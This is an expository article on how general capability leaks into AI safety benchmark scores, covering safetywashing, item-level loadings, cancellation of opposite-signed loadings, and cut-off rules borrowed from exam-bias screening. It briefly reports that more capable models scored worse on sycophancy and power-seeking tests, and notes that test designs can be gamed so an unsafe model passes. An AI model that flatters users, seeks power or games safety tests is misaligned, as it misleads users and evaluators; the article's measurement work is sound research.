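# Item cut-offs and whole-test targets for keeping general capability out of AI safety test scores

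## How a safety test's link to capability is measured

A safety benchmark is a standard test of how an AI model behaves where it could do harm. It consists of items, each a scored question, prompt or task. The widely used benchmark HarmBench has 400 items, all requests that a model should refuse, such as writing a phishing email. A grader, usually another AI model, marks each answer as safe or unsafe, and the total score is the sum or average of those marks. Researchers compare total scores across a panel, the set of AI models whose results they have.

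According to *Validity*, a Stanford text on measurement in AI, people read a benchmark score as a measure of a hidden property of the system, and they expect it to hold on other items of the same kind. For a safety benchmark, the hidden property is a safety trait, perhaps a tendency to refuse harmful requests or to avoid falsehoods. But general capability, the broad skill behind a model's results on mathematics, reading and common-sense tests, is also a hidden property, and it can drive answers on the safety benchmark too.

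TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. A model may do well on it because its developer trained it not to repeat falsehoods, or because it knows more. A developer who trains a larger model on more data can therefore get a better truthfulness score without doing any safety work, and can advertise the new model as safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave this practice its name. The extra knowledge may well make the model more truthful, but it may also make it more useful to someone who wants to build a weapon, which the truthfulness score doesn't measure.

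### From a table of models to one correlation

Ren and colleagues measure how closely each safety benchmark follows capability. They begin with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each of twelve capability benchmarks. These include MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HellaSwag (common-sense completion of short passages). They rescale every column to mean 0 and variance 1 so that benchmarks with more widely spread scores don't count for more.

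Next they reduce the twelve columns to one capability score per model, which is a weighted sum of the columns. They use principal component analysis to find the weights (with squares that add up to 1) that make this sum vary most from model to model. The resulting sum is called the first principal component. Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, a large open model of the time, scored 4.85. Llama-3 8B Instruct scored 1.10, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56.

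The researchers did this separately for 27 base models, which have had no chat training, and 26 chat models. The first component explained 78.3% of the variance in the base models' results and 70.8% in the chat models'. These shares are high because the capability benchmarks mostly rank models in a similar order. The average pairwise correlation between benchmarks was 0.675 among chat models. With twelve benchmarks, that average implies that the first component explains roughly (1 + 11 × 0.675) / 12, or 70%, of the variance.

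The last step brings in the safety benchmark. The researchers turn its scores so that higher always means safer, rank the models by it, rank them again by capability score, and correlate the two rankings. This is Spearman's correlation. It is 1 if both orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they have nothing to do with each other. The result is the benchmark's capability correlation. As a check, Ren and colleagues also correlated safety scores with the computing power that went into training, which they could find or estimate for 21 of the 26 chat models. The two figures usually came out close: for TruthfulQA, 81.2% with capability and 83.1% with compute. (They write correlations as percentages, so 81.2% means 0.812.)

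Some of their results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Capability correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long passages, for research on human oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognition of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that suits human preferences | 78.7% |
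| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Refusal in spite of trick prompts | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Little harmful or power-seeking conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Little repetition of the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology part | Little knowledge of use for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined were closely tied to capability. The most instructive contrast is probably between ETHICS and the two tests below HarmBench in the table, MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test. ETHICS checks whether a model can recognise what is right, which is a kind of knowledge. The other two measure what a model tends to do, and the more capable models of 2024 did worse on them. Ren and colleagues offer this distinction between knowledge and tendency only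 as a suggestion. In general, they think that verbal arguments predict these correlations badly and that researchers have to measure them.

How a test is scored can affect its link to capability as much as its subject does. One example is calibration, which is whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. On MMLU, the Brier score, which mixes calibration with accuracy, correlated 95.5% with accuracy across chat models. A formula that measures only calibration error correlated 20.1%.

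Ren and colleagues warn that readers can tell little about a benchmark's quality from a low correlation with capability. If someone marked a test by tossing coins, its scores would also have a correlation near zero.

A high correlation also needs careful interpretation. Later models tend to be more capable and have often had more safety training too, so capability and safety could rise together even if neither caused the other. The correlation can also depend on which models are tested. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested models on R-Judge, in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and judges whether they were unsafe. One of their measures was the share of harmless records that a model correctly passed. Its correlation with MMLU was 0.85 on their first nine models but 0.16 on 20 models.

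The percentages in the table therefore describe the models of 2024, nearly all far weaker than current ones. The broad pattern has held up better than the individual figures. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same safety concept. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was negative. They repeated their analyses separately on models from before and after October 2024 and reached much the same conclusions.

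### From the whole test to the single item

A capability correlation is one number for a whole test, even when the test contains very different items. BBQ, a test of social bias, for example, has ambiguous questions, where the correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information, and disambiguated questions, where the passage provides the answer. Ren and colleagues found a capability correlation of −37.3% for the ambiguous part and 76.8% for the disambiguated part.

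*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, analyses individual questions. It is a statistical model fitted to the answers of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The fit used no information about what each benchmark was meant to test, yet it recovered two main dimensions, which Ai2 identifies as safety and general reasoning. BBQ as a whole correlated 0.85 with reasoning and hardly at all with safety. WildJailbreak, a test of jailbreak prompts, mostly measured safety, but 250 of its 2,250 prompts are harmless requests that a model should answer, and these were linked more to reasoning. In HarmBench, the copyright items, such as requests for song lyrics, differed from the rest.

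If items differ this much, a builder might want to keep the good ones and drop the rest, which requires measuring each item separately. An item's capability loading, c, is the correlation across the panel between the item's result and general capability. Its safety loading, s, is the correlation between the item's result and the safety trait. Capability loading is similar to discriminant validity in personality testing, which *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025) treats as an item's correlation with traits it isn't meant to measure.

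A simple model ties the two together:

x = c·G + s·T + e

Here x is the item's result, G is general capability and T is the safety trait, all three rescaled across the panel to mean 0 and variance 1. The remainder e is whatever else moves this item's result, and the model assumes that it is unrelated to G, to T and to the remainders of other items. The two traits are, to begin with, independent of each other. The item's variance then splits neatly:

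1 = c² + s² + variance of e

For an item with c = 0.3 and s = 0.4, capability explains 9% of the variance, safety explains 16%, and the remainder accounts for the other 75%. If c and s are both close to zero, the remainder accounts for nearly all of the variance, and the item is noise-dominated. A negative c means that more capable models do worse on the item.

These formulas use Pearson correlations, which are calculated from the scores themselves, because there are exact rules for the variance of a sum of scores but not for ranks. When scores are roughly normally distributed, Pearson and rank-based Spearman correlations differ by less than 0.02, so Ren and colleagues' percentages are close enough to use here.

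The model leaves out a good deal, including the effect of pass-fail scoring. Most items are pass or fail, and a pass-fail result cannot correlate perfectly with a trait that varies continuously. If capability has a normal distribution, the highest possible loading is about 0.80 for an item that half the panel passes and about 0.47 for one that 95% pass, so a very easy item may have a low c just because it is easy.

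The single safety trait is a simplification too. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined the results of 81 models on 398 HarmBench items. Three underlying traits, one each for direct requests, requests set in a longer context and copyright requests, predicted unseen answers clearly better than one trait did. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found something similar across eight benchmarks, where one factor explained 47% of the differences between models and three explained 77%. T is best taken as the trait a given builder has in mind.

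Remainders can also be correlated across items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports a statistical analysis that sorted one reasoning task's items into clusters. The items in each cluster had the same correct answer, so their remainders were presumably not independent.

The traits may also not be independent. Suppose safety rises with capability, with a correlation of 0.5 between G and T. An item with s = 0.6 and no direct dependence on capability would still correlate 0.3 with capability, and a builder who dropped it for that reason would lose a good safety item.

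A test builder can estimate c, an item's link to general capability (G), from a table of results by using the capability score in place of G. Nobody can estimate s, the item's link to the safety trait, in the same way, because the only measures of that trait are the safety tests themselves. The usual substitute is the item-total correlation, which is the correlation between an item's result and the total score. But the total score also reflects capability, so an item can have a high item-total correlation without measuring safety at all. Any rule that drops items based on c does not account for s.

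### Reliability and two kinds of noise

Reliability is the share of the total score's variance that comes from what the items have in common, and so would recur with other items of the same kind. In the model, the common part of a sum of items has variance A = (Σc)² + (Σs)², where Σ means adding up over all the items. The remainders contribute U = Σ(1 − c² − s²). Then

reliability = A / (A + U)

Ten items with c = 0.3 and s = 0.4 have a reliability of 0.77, and a hundred of them have a reliability of 0.97. Longer tests are more reliable because the variance from what the items share grows with the square of the number of items, while the variance from what is unique to each item grows only in proportion to that number. A hundred items with c = 0.5 and s = 0 also have a reliability of 0.97, so high reliability shows that a test measures something consistently, even if it measures capability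 rather than safety.

The remainder has two parts that behave differently. One is run-to-run noise, which means the same model may get a different mark when given the same prompt again. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the least random setting for their models' answers and still found that a model served over the internet does not exactly reproduce its own responses. Many studies cannot detect this noise. Wang and colleagues ran each model once per benchmark, and they note that their error estimates do not include variation between runs.

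The other part is stable but specific to one item. A model may refuse a certain request every time because of some quirk of wording or training data, yet comply with others just like it. Such quirks seem common. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs of models whose estimated abilities were too close for a 40-item test to tell them apart. These pairs still disagreed on a median of 1,052 of about 5,000 items. Some of that disagreement must be run-to-run noise, but probably not most of it. When the researchers collected fresh answers from 16 models and matched them to earlier ones, they correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models, which would be hard if item-by-item differences did not last.

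Run-to-run noise should be separated from the stable part of the remainder because an item can give repeatable scores that carry over poorly to other items. Suppose that of the 75% remainder in the example above, 20 points are run-to-run noise and 55 are stable. Two runs of the same item on the same panel would correlate at 0.80, so the item would look dependable, yet only 25% of its variance would carry over to another item of the same kind. Averaging repeated runs reduces only the run-to-run noise, while adding items reduces both parts.

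### Three rules, and what builders do now

A builder who has estimated the capability loading, c, of every item can use it to select items in three ways. With a loading cut-off, the builder drops every item whose loading exceeds a fixed number, such as 0.3. With a retained fraction, the builder ranks the items by loading and keeps a fixed share of the lowest, such as half. With a whole-test target, the builder drops items until the total score's correlation with capability reaches a chosen value.

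No published safety benchmark appears to have screened its items by a capability cut-off. Ren and colleagues recommend that builders of new safety tests report each test's correlation with capability and design for a low one, but this recommendation doesn't specify how to pick the items. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice as giving every item to every model and taking a plain average. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass-fail rates, typically without any margin of error.

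Spagliardi and colleagues, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues and Ai2 select items for a different purpose, to replace a long test with a short one. They look for the items that best separate one model from another. With 10% of the questions, Ai2 generally got nearly the same results about which models were stronger. This kind of selection may work against a capability screen. If a researcher fits a single "safety ability" to a test whose results mostly follow capability, the items that separate models best will tend to have the largest capability loadings. WMDP is a likely example. Spagliardi and colleagues fitted one safety ability to its biology questions, and in Ai2's analysis WMDP scores correlated −0.89 with general reasoning and showed no significant link to safety. Ai2 also notes a risk common to all screening tools, that someone could use the same estimates to remove the most informative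 safety questions and leave a test that an unsafe model can pass.

As an alternative, Desai and colleagues suggest keeping all the items and statistically subtracting the common capability component from each benchmark's results, but they leave this to future work. There is no worked example from AI safety, so the cases for the three rules have to draw on educational testing, personality testing and the filtering of machine-learning datasets.

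## How item loadings add up or cancel in the total score

A builder can check every item of a safety test, find that each has little to do with capability, and still end up with a total score that mostly ranks models by capability. A short calculation shows when this happens. It applies under any of the three rules, because it only concerns the sum of the remaining items.

### From one item to a thousand

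Take k items that all have the same capability loading, c, and the same safety loading, s, and suppose for now that capability and safety are unrelated across the panel. Each item's result is c·G + s·T + e, as before, so the sum of k items is

total = kc·G + ks·T + the sum of the k remainders

Since G and T both have variance 1, capability contributes k²c² to the variance of the total and safety contributes k²s². The remainders have nothing to do with each other, so their variances just add up, to k(1 − c² − s²). The covariance between the total and G is kc. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the total gives the correlation (G's own standard deviation is 1):

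capability correlation = kc / √(k²(c² + s²) + k(1 − c² − s²))

For a single item, this is simply c. For longer tests, it helps to divide the top and the bottom by k. The last term under the root then becomes (1 − c² − s²)/k, which fades away as k grows, and the correlation tends to

c / √(c² + s²)

This limit depends only on the ratio of c to s, so doubling both loadings doesn't change it. The size of the loadings affects how many items it takes to get close to the limit.

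| Number of items | c = 0.05, s = 0.033 | c = 0.15, s = 0.10 | c = 0.45, s = 0.30 | c = 0.15, s = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| 200 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Limit | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.35 |

Small capability loadings can add up to a strong correlation between the total score and capability. If each item has a capability loading of c = 0.15 and a safety loading of s = 0.10, the total correlates 0.53 with capability for 20 items and 0.78 for 200. If the items measured safety better, with s = 0.40 and the same c, the correlation would never exceed 0.35, however many items the test had.

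In a single item with c = 0.15 and s = 0.10, the remainder makes up 97% of the variance. But a model that passes one item because of a quirk of wording will fail another because of a different quirk, and over many items these effects largely cancel. Capability shifts every item's score slightly in the same direction. As in the reliability formula, the shared variance therefore grows faster than the remainders' variance as items are added. With these loadings, the two are equal at about 30 items. At 200 items, the shared part is 87% of the total score's variance, and capability accounts for more than two thirds of that part.

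A cut-off on c alone does not control how strongly the total score correlates with capability, because that correlation also depends on s. A limit of 0.20 on c would pass all the items with c = 0.15, both in the test whose total correlates 0.78 with capability and in the one whose total correlates 0.35. The same limit would drop every item with c = 0.25 and s = 0.60, although the total of 200 such items would correlate only 0.38 with capability.

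A stricter cut-off doesn't solve this problem. To keep the limit at or below 0.3, c can be at most about 0.31 times s, which is 0.13 if s is 0.40 but only 0.03 if s is 0.10. With a panel of 50 models, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.14, so a builder couldn't tell a loading of 0.03 from one of 0.15 using a single item. The total's correlation of 0.78 would be easy to detect on the same panel.

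The calculations so far assume that capability and safety are independent. Now suppose they correlate 0.5, as in the earlier example of a pure safety item whose capability loading of 0.3 comes only from that correlation. As a test made of such items gets longer, its correlation with capability approaches 0.5, the correlation between the traits. Choosing among items that measure only safety cannot bring a long test's correlation below that. To get lower, the builder would have to add items on which capability itself lowers the score.

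### Loadings of opposite sign

Real items differ from each other, and the formula for unlike items replaces kc with the sum of the capability loadings and ks with the sum of the safety loadings:

capability correlation = Σc / √((Σc)² + (Σs)² + Σ(1 − c² − s²))

Capability loadings with opposite signs can cancel in the total score. If a test has fifty items at c = +0.4 and fifty at c = −0.4, the loadings sum to zero, so the total has no correlation with capability, whatever the values of s. But if s is 0.3 for every item, the score on the fifty positive items alone correlates 0.78 with capability, and the score on the fifty negative items correlates −0.78.

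Within the statistical model, a more capable AI system gains on one half of the items exactly what it loses on the other, so the total score mostly reflects safety. The total of all hundred items correlates 0.96 with the safety trait, compared with 0.58 for either half alone.

Cancellation is risky because it depends on which models are tested. If newer models all pass the fifty items that favour capable models, those items no longer separate one model from another. The total score's correlation with capability then becomes that of the other fifty items, −0.78, even though the test hasn't changed.

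Dropping items can upset the balance in the same way. A cut-off that removes every item with c above 0.3 removes the whole positive half and leaves the negative half, so the capability correlation goes from 0 to −0.78. Keeping the 50% of items with the lowest loadings has the same result. Applying the cut-off to the absolute value of the loading would remove all hundred items here. Mixed signs occur in practice, as in the two parts of BBQ.

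Safety loadings can cancel too, which does more harm. Some benchmarks, such as XSTest and OR-Bench, contain both unsafe requests a model should refuse and safe requests it should answer. A model that refuses a lot does well on the unsafe requests and badly on the safe ones. Desai and colleagues scored the two parts separately and found an average correlation of −0.42 between refusal and over-refusal benchmarks.

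Now suppose T is the tendency to refuse, and a test has fifty items with s = +0.4 and fifty with s = −0.4, all with c = 0.10. Each half correlates only 0.23 with capability. In the combined total, the tendency to refuse cancels out and capability doesn't, so the correlation rises to 0.74. This correlation may be legitimate, since a model needs some skill to tell a dangerous request from one that only sounds dangerous. But a builder who had measured only the separate halves would not have known the total was so strongly correlated with capability.

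### The same arithmetic in educational testing

Educational testers have studied the same problem in groups of people. They call an item biased, or say it shows differential item functioning, if people from two groups who are equally good at the skill the test is meant to measure have different chances of getting it right. Here, capability corresponds to group membership, and safety corresponds to that skill.

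Bao, Dayton and Hendrickson (2009), in *Differential Item Functioning Amplification and Cancellation in a Reading Test*, describe how item biases can amplify or cancel in the total score. In amplification, biases too small to detect in single items can become detectable when the items are added up. In cancellation, clear biases in opposite directions can disappear from the sum. Chalmers (2016), in *A Differential Response Functioning Framework for Understanding Item, Bundle, and Test Bias*, points out that a biased test must therefore contain biased items, but that biased items don't always make the whole test biased.

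In *Impact of Differential Item Functioning on Subsequent Statistical Conclusions*, Li and Zumbo (2009) used simulations to study how much item bias it takes to mislead someone who only looks at total scores. They built a 38-item test with item characteristics taken from the grammar section of TOEFL, an English exam for foreign students, and gave it to two simulated groups of equal ability. Then they made 1, 4, 8 or 16 of the items harder for one group.

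The simulations covered three sizes of bias and groups of 25, 50, 125 or 250 people, with 5,000 runs of each combination. Each run compared the groups' average scores using a t-test at the 5% level. Since the groups were equally able, any significant difference was a false positive.

Without biased items, false alarms occurred in 5.2% to 5.3% of runs, as expected. With one biased item, the rate stayed between 4% and 6%, except with the largest bias and 250 people per group, where it was still below 7.5%. One biased item changed the apparent difference between the groups by less than 0.03 standard deviations. Four items with a small bias also had little effect.

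With 16 biased items, the false-alarm rate was too high for every size of bias and every group size. With eight, it was too high whenever the bias was medium or large. Larger groups raised the rate because adding people reduces the chance variation in the averages but not the bias.

Li and Zumbo then kept 16 biased items and varied how many favoured each group. An even split of eight and eight brought the false alarm rate back to normal. Partial balance was sometimes enough to keep the t-test's rate acceptable, as with a 5 to 11 split when the bias was small and each group had 50 people, or a 6 to 10 split when the bias was larger and each group had 25. The rate rose as the split became more uneven.

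All biased items in a given run had the same size of bias, so they balanced more neatly than they would in a real test. Still, the results fit the formula well, in which the total's bias depends on the signed sum of the item biases. They also help explain an argument reported in *DIF matters* that removing the most biased items can make the total more biased, because those items may have been offsetting others.

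The biases in this literature are usually mild compared with capability loadings. Wang and Reeve (2021), in *Evaluations of the sum-score-based and item response theory-based tests*, simulated health questionnaires in which 40% of the questions were biased against one group of patients. On average, this lowered the group's expected total by 0.22 standard deviations. For two groups of equal size, that is a correlation of about 0.11 between group and total score, compared with TruthfulQA's correlation of 0.81 with capability. If mild biases in a minority of items can produce false findings in education, the risk is greater for a safety test in which nearly every item slightly favours more capable models.

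Bao and colleagues analysed real answers to an ACT reading exam for US college applicants, which had four passages with ten questions each. They estimated how much easier or harder each passage was for a group than its reading ability would suggest, in standard deviations of that ability. A story about party invitations favoured girls by 0.42 and a passage about Victorian houses favoured them by 0.20, but one about a politician favoured boys by 0.16, so these effects partly cancel in the total score. The effects add up when white students are compared with minority students, because all four passages favoured white students, by 0.74, 0.44, 0.68 and 0.43.

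The second comparison needs some caution because its statistical model assumed that both groups had the same average reading ability. If schooling had left a real difference in reading skill, the model would have counted it as an effect of the passages. Safety tests run the same risk if more capable AI models really are safer.

Biases can cancel between people as well as between items. Chalmers describes tests that favour one group among weaker test-takers and the other group among stronger ones, so that the average bias is close to zero. Similarly, a safety score could rise with capability among weak models and fall with it among strong ones. Its correlation with capability across the whole panel might then be near zero, even though capability would affect scores considerably in both groups.

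A simple way to check whether item biases cancel is to add them up twice, once with their signs and once without. *Measurement equivalence of the Four-Dimensional Symptom Questionnaire (4DSQ)* does this for a questionnaire on psychological complaints. In the hundred-item example above, the average loading is 0 with signs and 0.4 without. A test builder who reports both figures shows readers that the total is balanced even though the individual items are far from neutral.

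### Totals that correlate and items that go their own way

The best available evidence on whether real AI benchmarks behave like this is indirect. Desai and colleagues compared their benchmarks in pairs, first by total scores and then item by item. The item analysis covered the 37 benchmarks that had pass-fail results and passed checks for reliable rankings.

For each pair, they asked whether one trait was enough to predict the models' answers. They used a standard formula:

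chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's level on the trait and b is the item's difficulty. In one version, each model has a single θ for both benchmarks, while in the other it has a separate θ for each. The researchers hid 20% of the results, fitted both versions to the rest, and checked how well each predicted the hidden results. They repeated this with ten random splits.

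They measured the quality of the predictions by AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the fitted formula gave a randomly chosen hidden pass a higher chance of passing than a randomly chosen hidden fail. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The gain in AUC from using two traits instead of one shows how much worse the predictions are when the two benchmarks are treated as measures of the same thing.

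For scale, the average gain between pairs of capability benchmarks was 0.012. It was also 0.012 between ethics and capability benchmarks, which fits the earlier finding that ethics tests mostly measure knowledge. It was 0.062 between refusal and over-refusal benchmarks, where models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other.

The two analyses mostly agreed, in that benchmarks whose totals correlated strongly needed only one trait. But Desai and colleagues identify three pairs where the analyses disagreed.

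| Safety benchmark | Capability benchmark | Correlation of totals | Gain in AUC from two traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM (social bias) | EntityMatching (whether two records describe the same thing) | 0.57 | 0.063 |
| SGBench-mcq (refusal, multiple choice) | Synthetic reasoning | 0.51 | 0.035 |
| SGBench-mcq | LSAT (law school admission questions) | 0.50 | 0.030 |

The totals for CALM and EntityMatching correlate 0.57, yet the gain for this pair is as large as the average for refusal and over-refusal. This could happen because capability's small effect on each item adds up in the total. Suppose two tests each have 200 items, and every item loads 0.3 on capability and 0.3 on a trait specific to its test. Two items from the same test then correlate 0.18, while two items from different tests correlate only 0.09, so separate traits would predict the items better than a single trait would. The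 totals still correlate 0.49, because each one sums the effect of capability over 200 items and capability is the only trait the tests share.

Other explanations are possible. The formula assumes that all items separate strong models from weak ones equally well. If the items in one benchmark do this much more sharply than those in the other, two traits will fit better even if both benchmarks rank the models the same way. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that the formula's assumptions probably don't hold for every benchmark, and they treat neither analysis as decisive. Three pairs out of a possible 666 are also too few to show how common the pattern is.

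The correlation between SGBench-mcq and LSAT may also come more from their shared multiple-choice format than from reasoning. In the ranking analysis, SGBench-mcq grouped with other multiple-choice benchmarks rather than with free-answer refusal tests. Desai and colleagues then tested what best predicted the correlation between any two benchmarks in their reasoning, comprehension and refusal groups. The coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format (multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, or free answers graded by an AI model) and 0.138 for sharing a concept.

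Format is therefore probably a third influence that adds up across items, next to capability and safety. If every item also has a loading m on some format-related trait, unrelated to the other two, the limit for a long test becomes

c / √(c² + s² + m²)

With c = 0.15, s = 0.10 and m = 0.30, the format effect lowers the limit of the total's correlation with capability from 0.83 to 0.43, but it also lowers the limit of its correlation with safety from 0.55 to 0.29. The lower capability correlation is therefore not an improvement.

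## The case for a limit on each item

A loading cut-off is the simplest of the three rules, because whether an item stays depends only on its own capability loading. A rule that retains a fixed fraction of items might keep an item with a loading of 0.18 in a poor pool but drop it from a good one. With a whole-test target, the decision would depend on what all the other items add up to.

A limit on each item makes each decision easy to check. If the builder publishes the limit and the table of results, an outsider who doubts an item only has to recompute one correlation. The limit also makes the test easy to extend. Safety tests need new items because developers may train on published ones and because, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note, there are many existing items that nearly all models pass or nearly all fail. With a fixed limit, the builder can run a new item on the panel and accept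 or reject it without changing the rest of the test.

A fixed limit also helps with tests that come in several editions. According to *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003), staff at Educational Testing Service (ETS), which makes TOEFL, try not to use up the least biased questions in the early editions of an exam, because the later ones would then become more and more biased. If every question in a pool has passed the same limit, the limit at least caps how biased the questions in the last edition can be.

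### Subscores, short forms and adaptive tests

The more important argument is that people may report parts of a test separately after its builder has finished it. In the earlier test with fifty items at c = +0.4 and fifty at c = −0.4, all with s = 0.3, the capability loadings cancel only in the full total. If someone reports the two halves separately, the half scores again correlate with capability at 0.78 and −0.78.

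Published scores from a single test can also differ in how closely they correlate with capability. On R-Judge, the correlation with MMLU was only 0.16 for scores on harmless records, but Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 for balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success on harmful and harmless records.

A short form can upset the balance of positive and negative loadings by chance. If someone draws ten of the hundred items at random, then about a third of the time at least seven of the ten loadings have the same sign, and the short form correlates 0.37 or more with capability, positively or negatively. If the builder had kept only items with loadings between −0.1 and 0.1, again with s = 0.3, the worst possible set of ten would correlate 0.23 with capability, and no set of any length could exceed 0.32.

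Researchers are already building short safety tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues made three fixed tests of 25 items each, one for each trait they had found. They also tried adaptive testing, in which software picks each question based on the model's earlier answers. Roughly ten questions were enough to recover a model's score on several of the benchmarks, which reduced the testing needed by 97% to 99%. Spagliardi and colleagues needed about a hundredth of the items on benchmarks where some items separate models much better than others do. In an adaptive test, two models may answer mostly different questions, so they have no common set of items whose loadings could cancel.

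In *DIF matters*, Tennant and Pallant simulated how biased items affect people's estimated traits as a questionnaire gets shorter. They measured the estimates in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so 0 logits means a 50% chance of passing a question and 0.5 logits means a 62% chance. Each simulated questionnaire had 400 respondents, half of them men, and two items that favoured men. They counted how many people's estimates shifted by more than 0.5 logits because of those two items.

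With 20 items, 0.75% of people shifted that far, compared with 4% with 10 items and 39.4% with 5. In another ten-item version, one item favoured men and the other favoured women by the same amount, and nobody shifted by more than 0.06 logits. If a short form included only one of those two items, nothing would offset its bias. Each case used only one simulated dataset, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but one would expect more people to shift on shorter tests.

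### Applying the limit

The procedure has five steps:

1. Score every item so that a higher result means safer, and correlate each item's result with the capability score across the panel.
2. Decide whether the limit applies to the signed loading or to its absolute value.
3. Fix the limit before looking at which items it would remove. Otherwise it is tempting to try several and keep the one with the most flattering total.
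4. Drop the items that exceed the limit.
5. Recompute the capability correlation and the reliability, both for the total and for any subscores the builder plans to publish.

One pass is enough. The capability score comes from other benchmarks, so an item's loading stays the same when other items go.

The second step makes more difference than it may seem to. Consider a test of 100 items in which 30 have c = 0.35, 40 have c = 0.10 and 30 have c = −0.35, all with s = 0.3. A limit of 0.2 gives these results:

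| Version of the test | Items left | Capability correlation of the total | Strongest correlation for any 30 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 | 0.13 | 0.72 or −0.72 |
| Signed limit | 70 | −0.28 | −0.72 |
| Absolute limit | 40 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

Both versions of the limit strengthen the total score's correlation with general capability, because they remove items that were offsetting each other. But only the absolute limit restricts how much general capability affects the individual parts of the test.

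A builder who only worries about safetywashing might still prefer the signed limit. A developer can't raise a model's score on items with negative loadings by making the model more capable. Those items may also reveal something real, such as the tendency of the more capable models of 2024 to be more sycophantic. But under the signed limit, a developer could do better on the test by releasing a weaker model. Only the absolute limit works for subscores and short forms, and the rest of this section assumes it.

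### How exam makers flag biased questions

The closest established practice is screening exam questions for differential item functioning, or DIF. According to Zieky, ETS first matches people from two groups on their test scores, so that it compares people of about equal skill. It then measures how much harder a question is for one group than for the other. ETS states this gap in delta, an older unit, and 1 logit is 2.35 delta. Its thresholds of 1.0 and 1.5 delta are therefore about 0.43 and 0.64 logits. If half of one group passes a question, a gap of 0.43 logits means 61% of the matched people in the other group pass it, and a gap of 0.64 means 65% do.

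| Category | Size of the gap and statistical test | What ETS does with the question |
|---|---|---|
| A | Below 0.43 logits, or not significantly different from zero | Uses it in preference to others |
| B | Everything between A and C | Uses it if there are too few A questions, smaller gaps first |
| C | At least 0.64 logits, and significantly above 0.43 | Uses it only if the test can't do without it |

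The limits apply to absolute values, so ETS treats a question that favours women the same way as one that favours men.

The categories combine size with significance because a large gap in a small sample may be due to chance, while nearly any gap in a huge sample is significant. Tristán (2006), in *An Adjustment for Sample Size in DIF Analysis*, checked a 21-item test for gender bias using the answers of 21,820 people, and 20 of the items had significant gaps. With 250 women and 250 men from the same data, only five did. If half of the 21,820 were women, a gap of about 0.05 logits, the difference between pass rates of 50% and 51%, would be significant for an item of medium difficulty, though few people would call it unfair.

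The ETS thresholds translate roughly into capability loadings. If the two groups are the more capable and less capable halves of a panel, and half of the models pass the item, gaps of 0.43 and 0.64 logits correspond to loadings of about 0.13 and 0.20. This gives a builder some precedent for a limit of 0.2, although ETS measures its gaps only among people of similar skill. The significance test would be harder to adopt, because in a panel of 50 models a gap would have to reach about 1.1 logits to be significant, and items could be placed in category A simply for lack of data.

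ETS's matching also can't detect a bias that all the questions share, which would be a serious weakness for safety tests. ETS matches people on the test itself, after a first pass that removes the most suspect questions from the matching score, so it can reveal only questions that are more biased than the others. For example, if 200 items all have c = 0.15 and s = 0.10, the total correlates 0.78 with capability. But among models with the same total, the more capable ones do no better on any single item than the less capable ones, so no item stands out. A loading cut-off doesn't have this problem because it compares each item with capability scores from outside the test.

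ETS doesn't treat a flag as proof of bias. Zieky gives the example of a question about breast cancer that women find easier than equally skilled men do. The question would be fair in an exam for nurses, who should all know the answer, but it might not be in a test of general knowledge. To use a category C question, staff have to document why they need it and why the gap isn't unfair, and another reviewer has to confirm that the question is necessary. If ETS learns only after the exam that a question is in category C, reviewers who didn't work on the test examine it, including some from outside ETS. Before reporting scores, ETS removes any question that may be unfair.

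Safety tests probably need a similar way to allow exceptions. A model needs some chemistry to recognise a disguised request for a nerve agent, so an item that tests this may have a high loading and still belong in the test. A builder could keep it and publish the reason.

### Requiring an item to measure something

An item that models pass or fail at random has a capability loading near zero, so it passes any limit on that loading. If good safety items in the pool tend to have moderate loadings, the limit is more likely to remove them than the random items.

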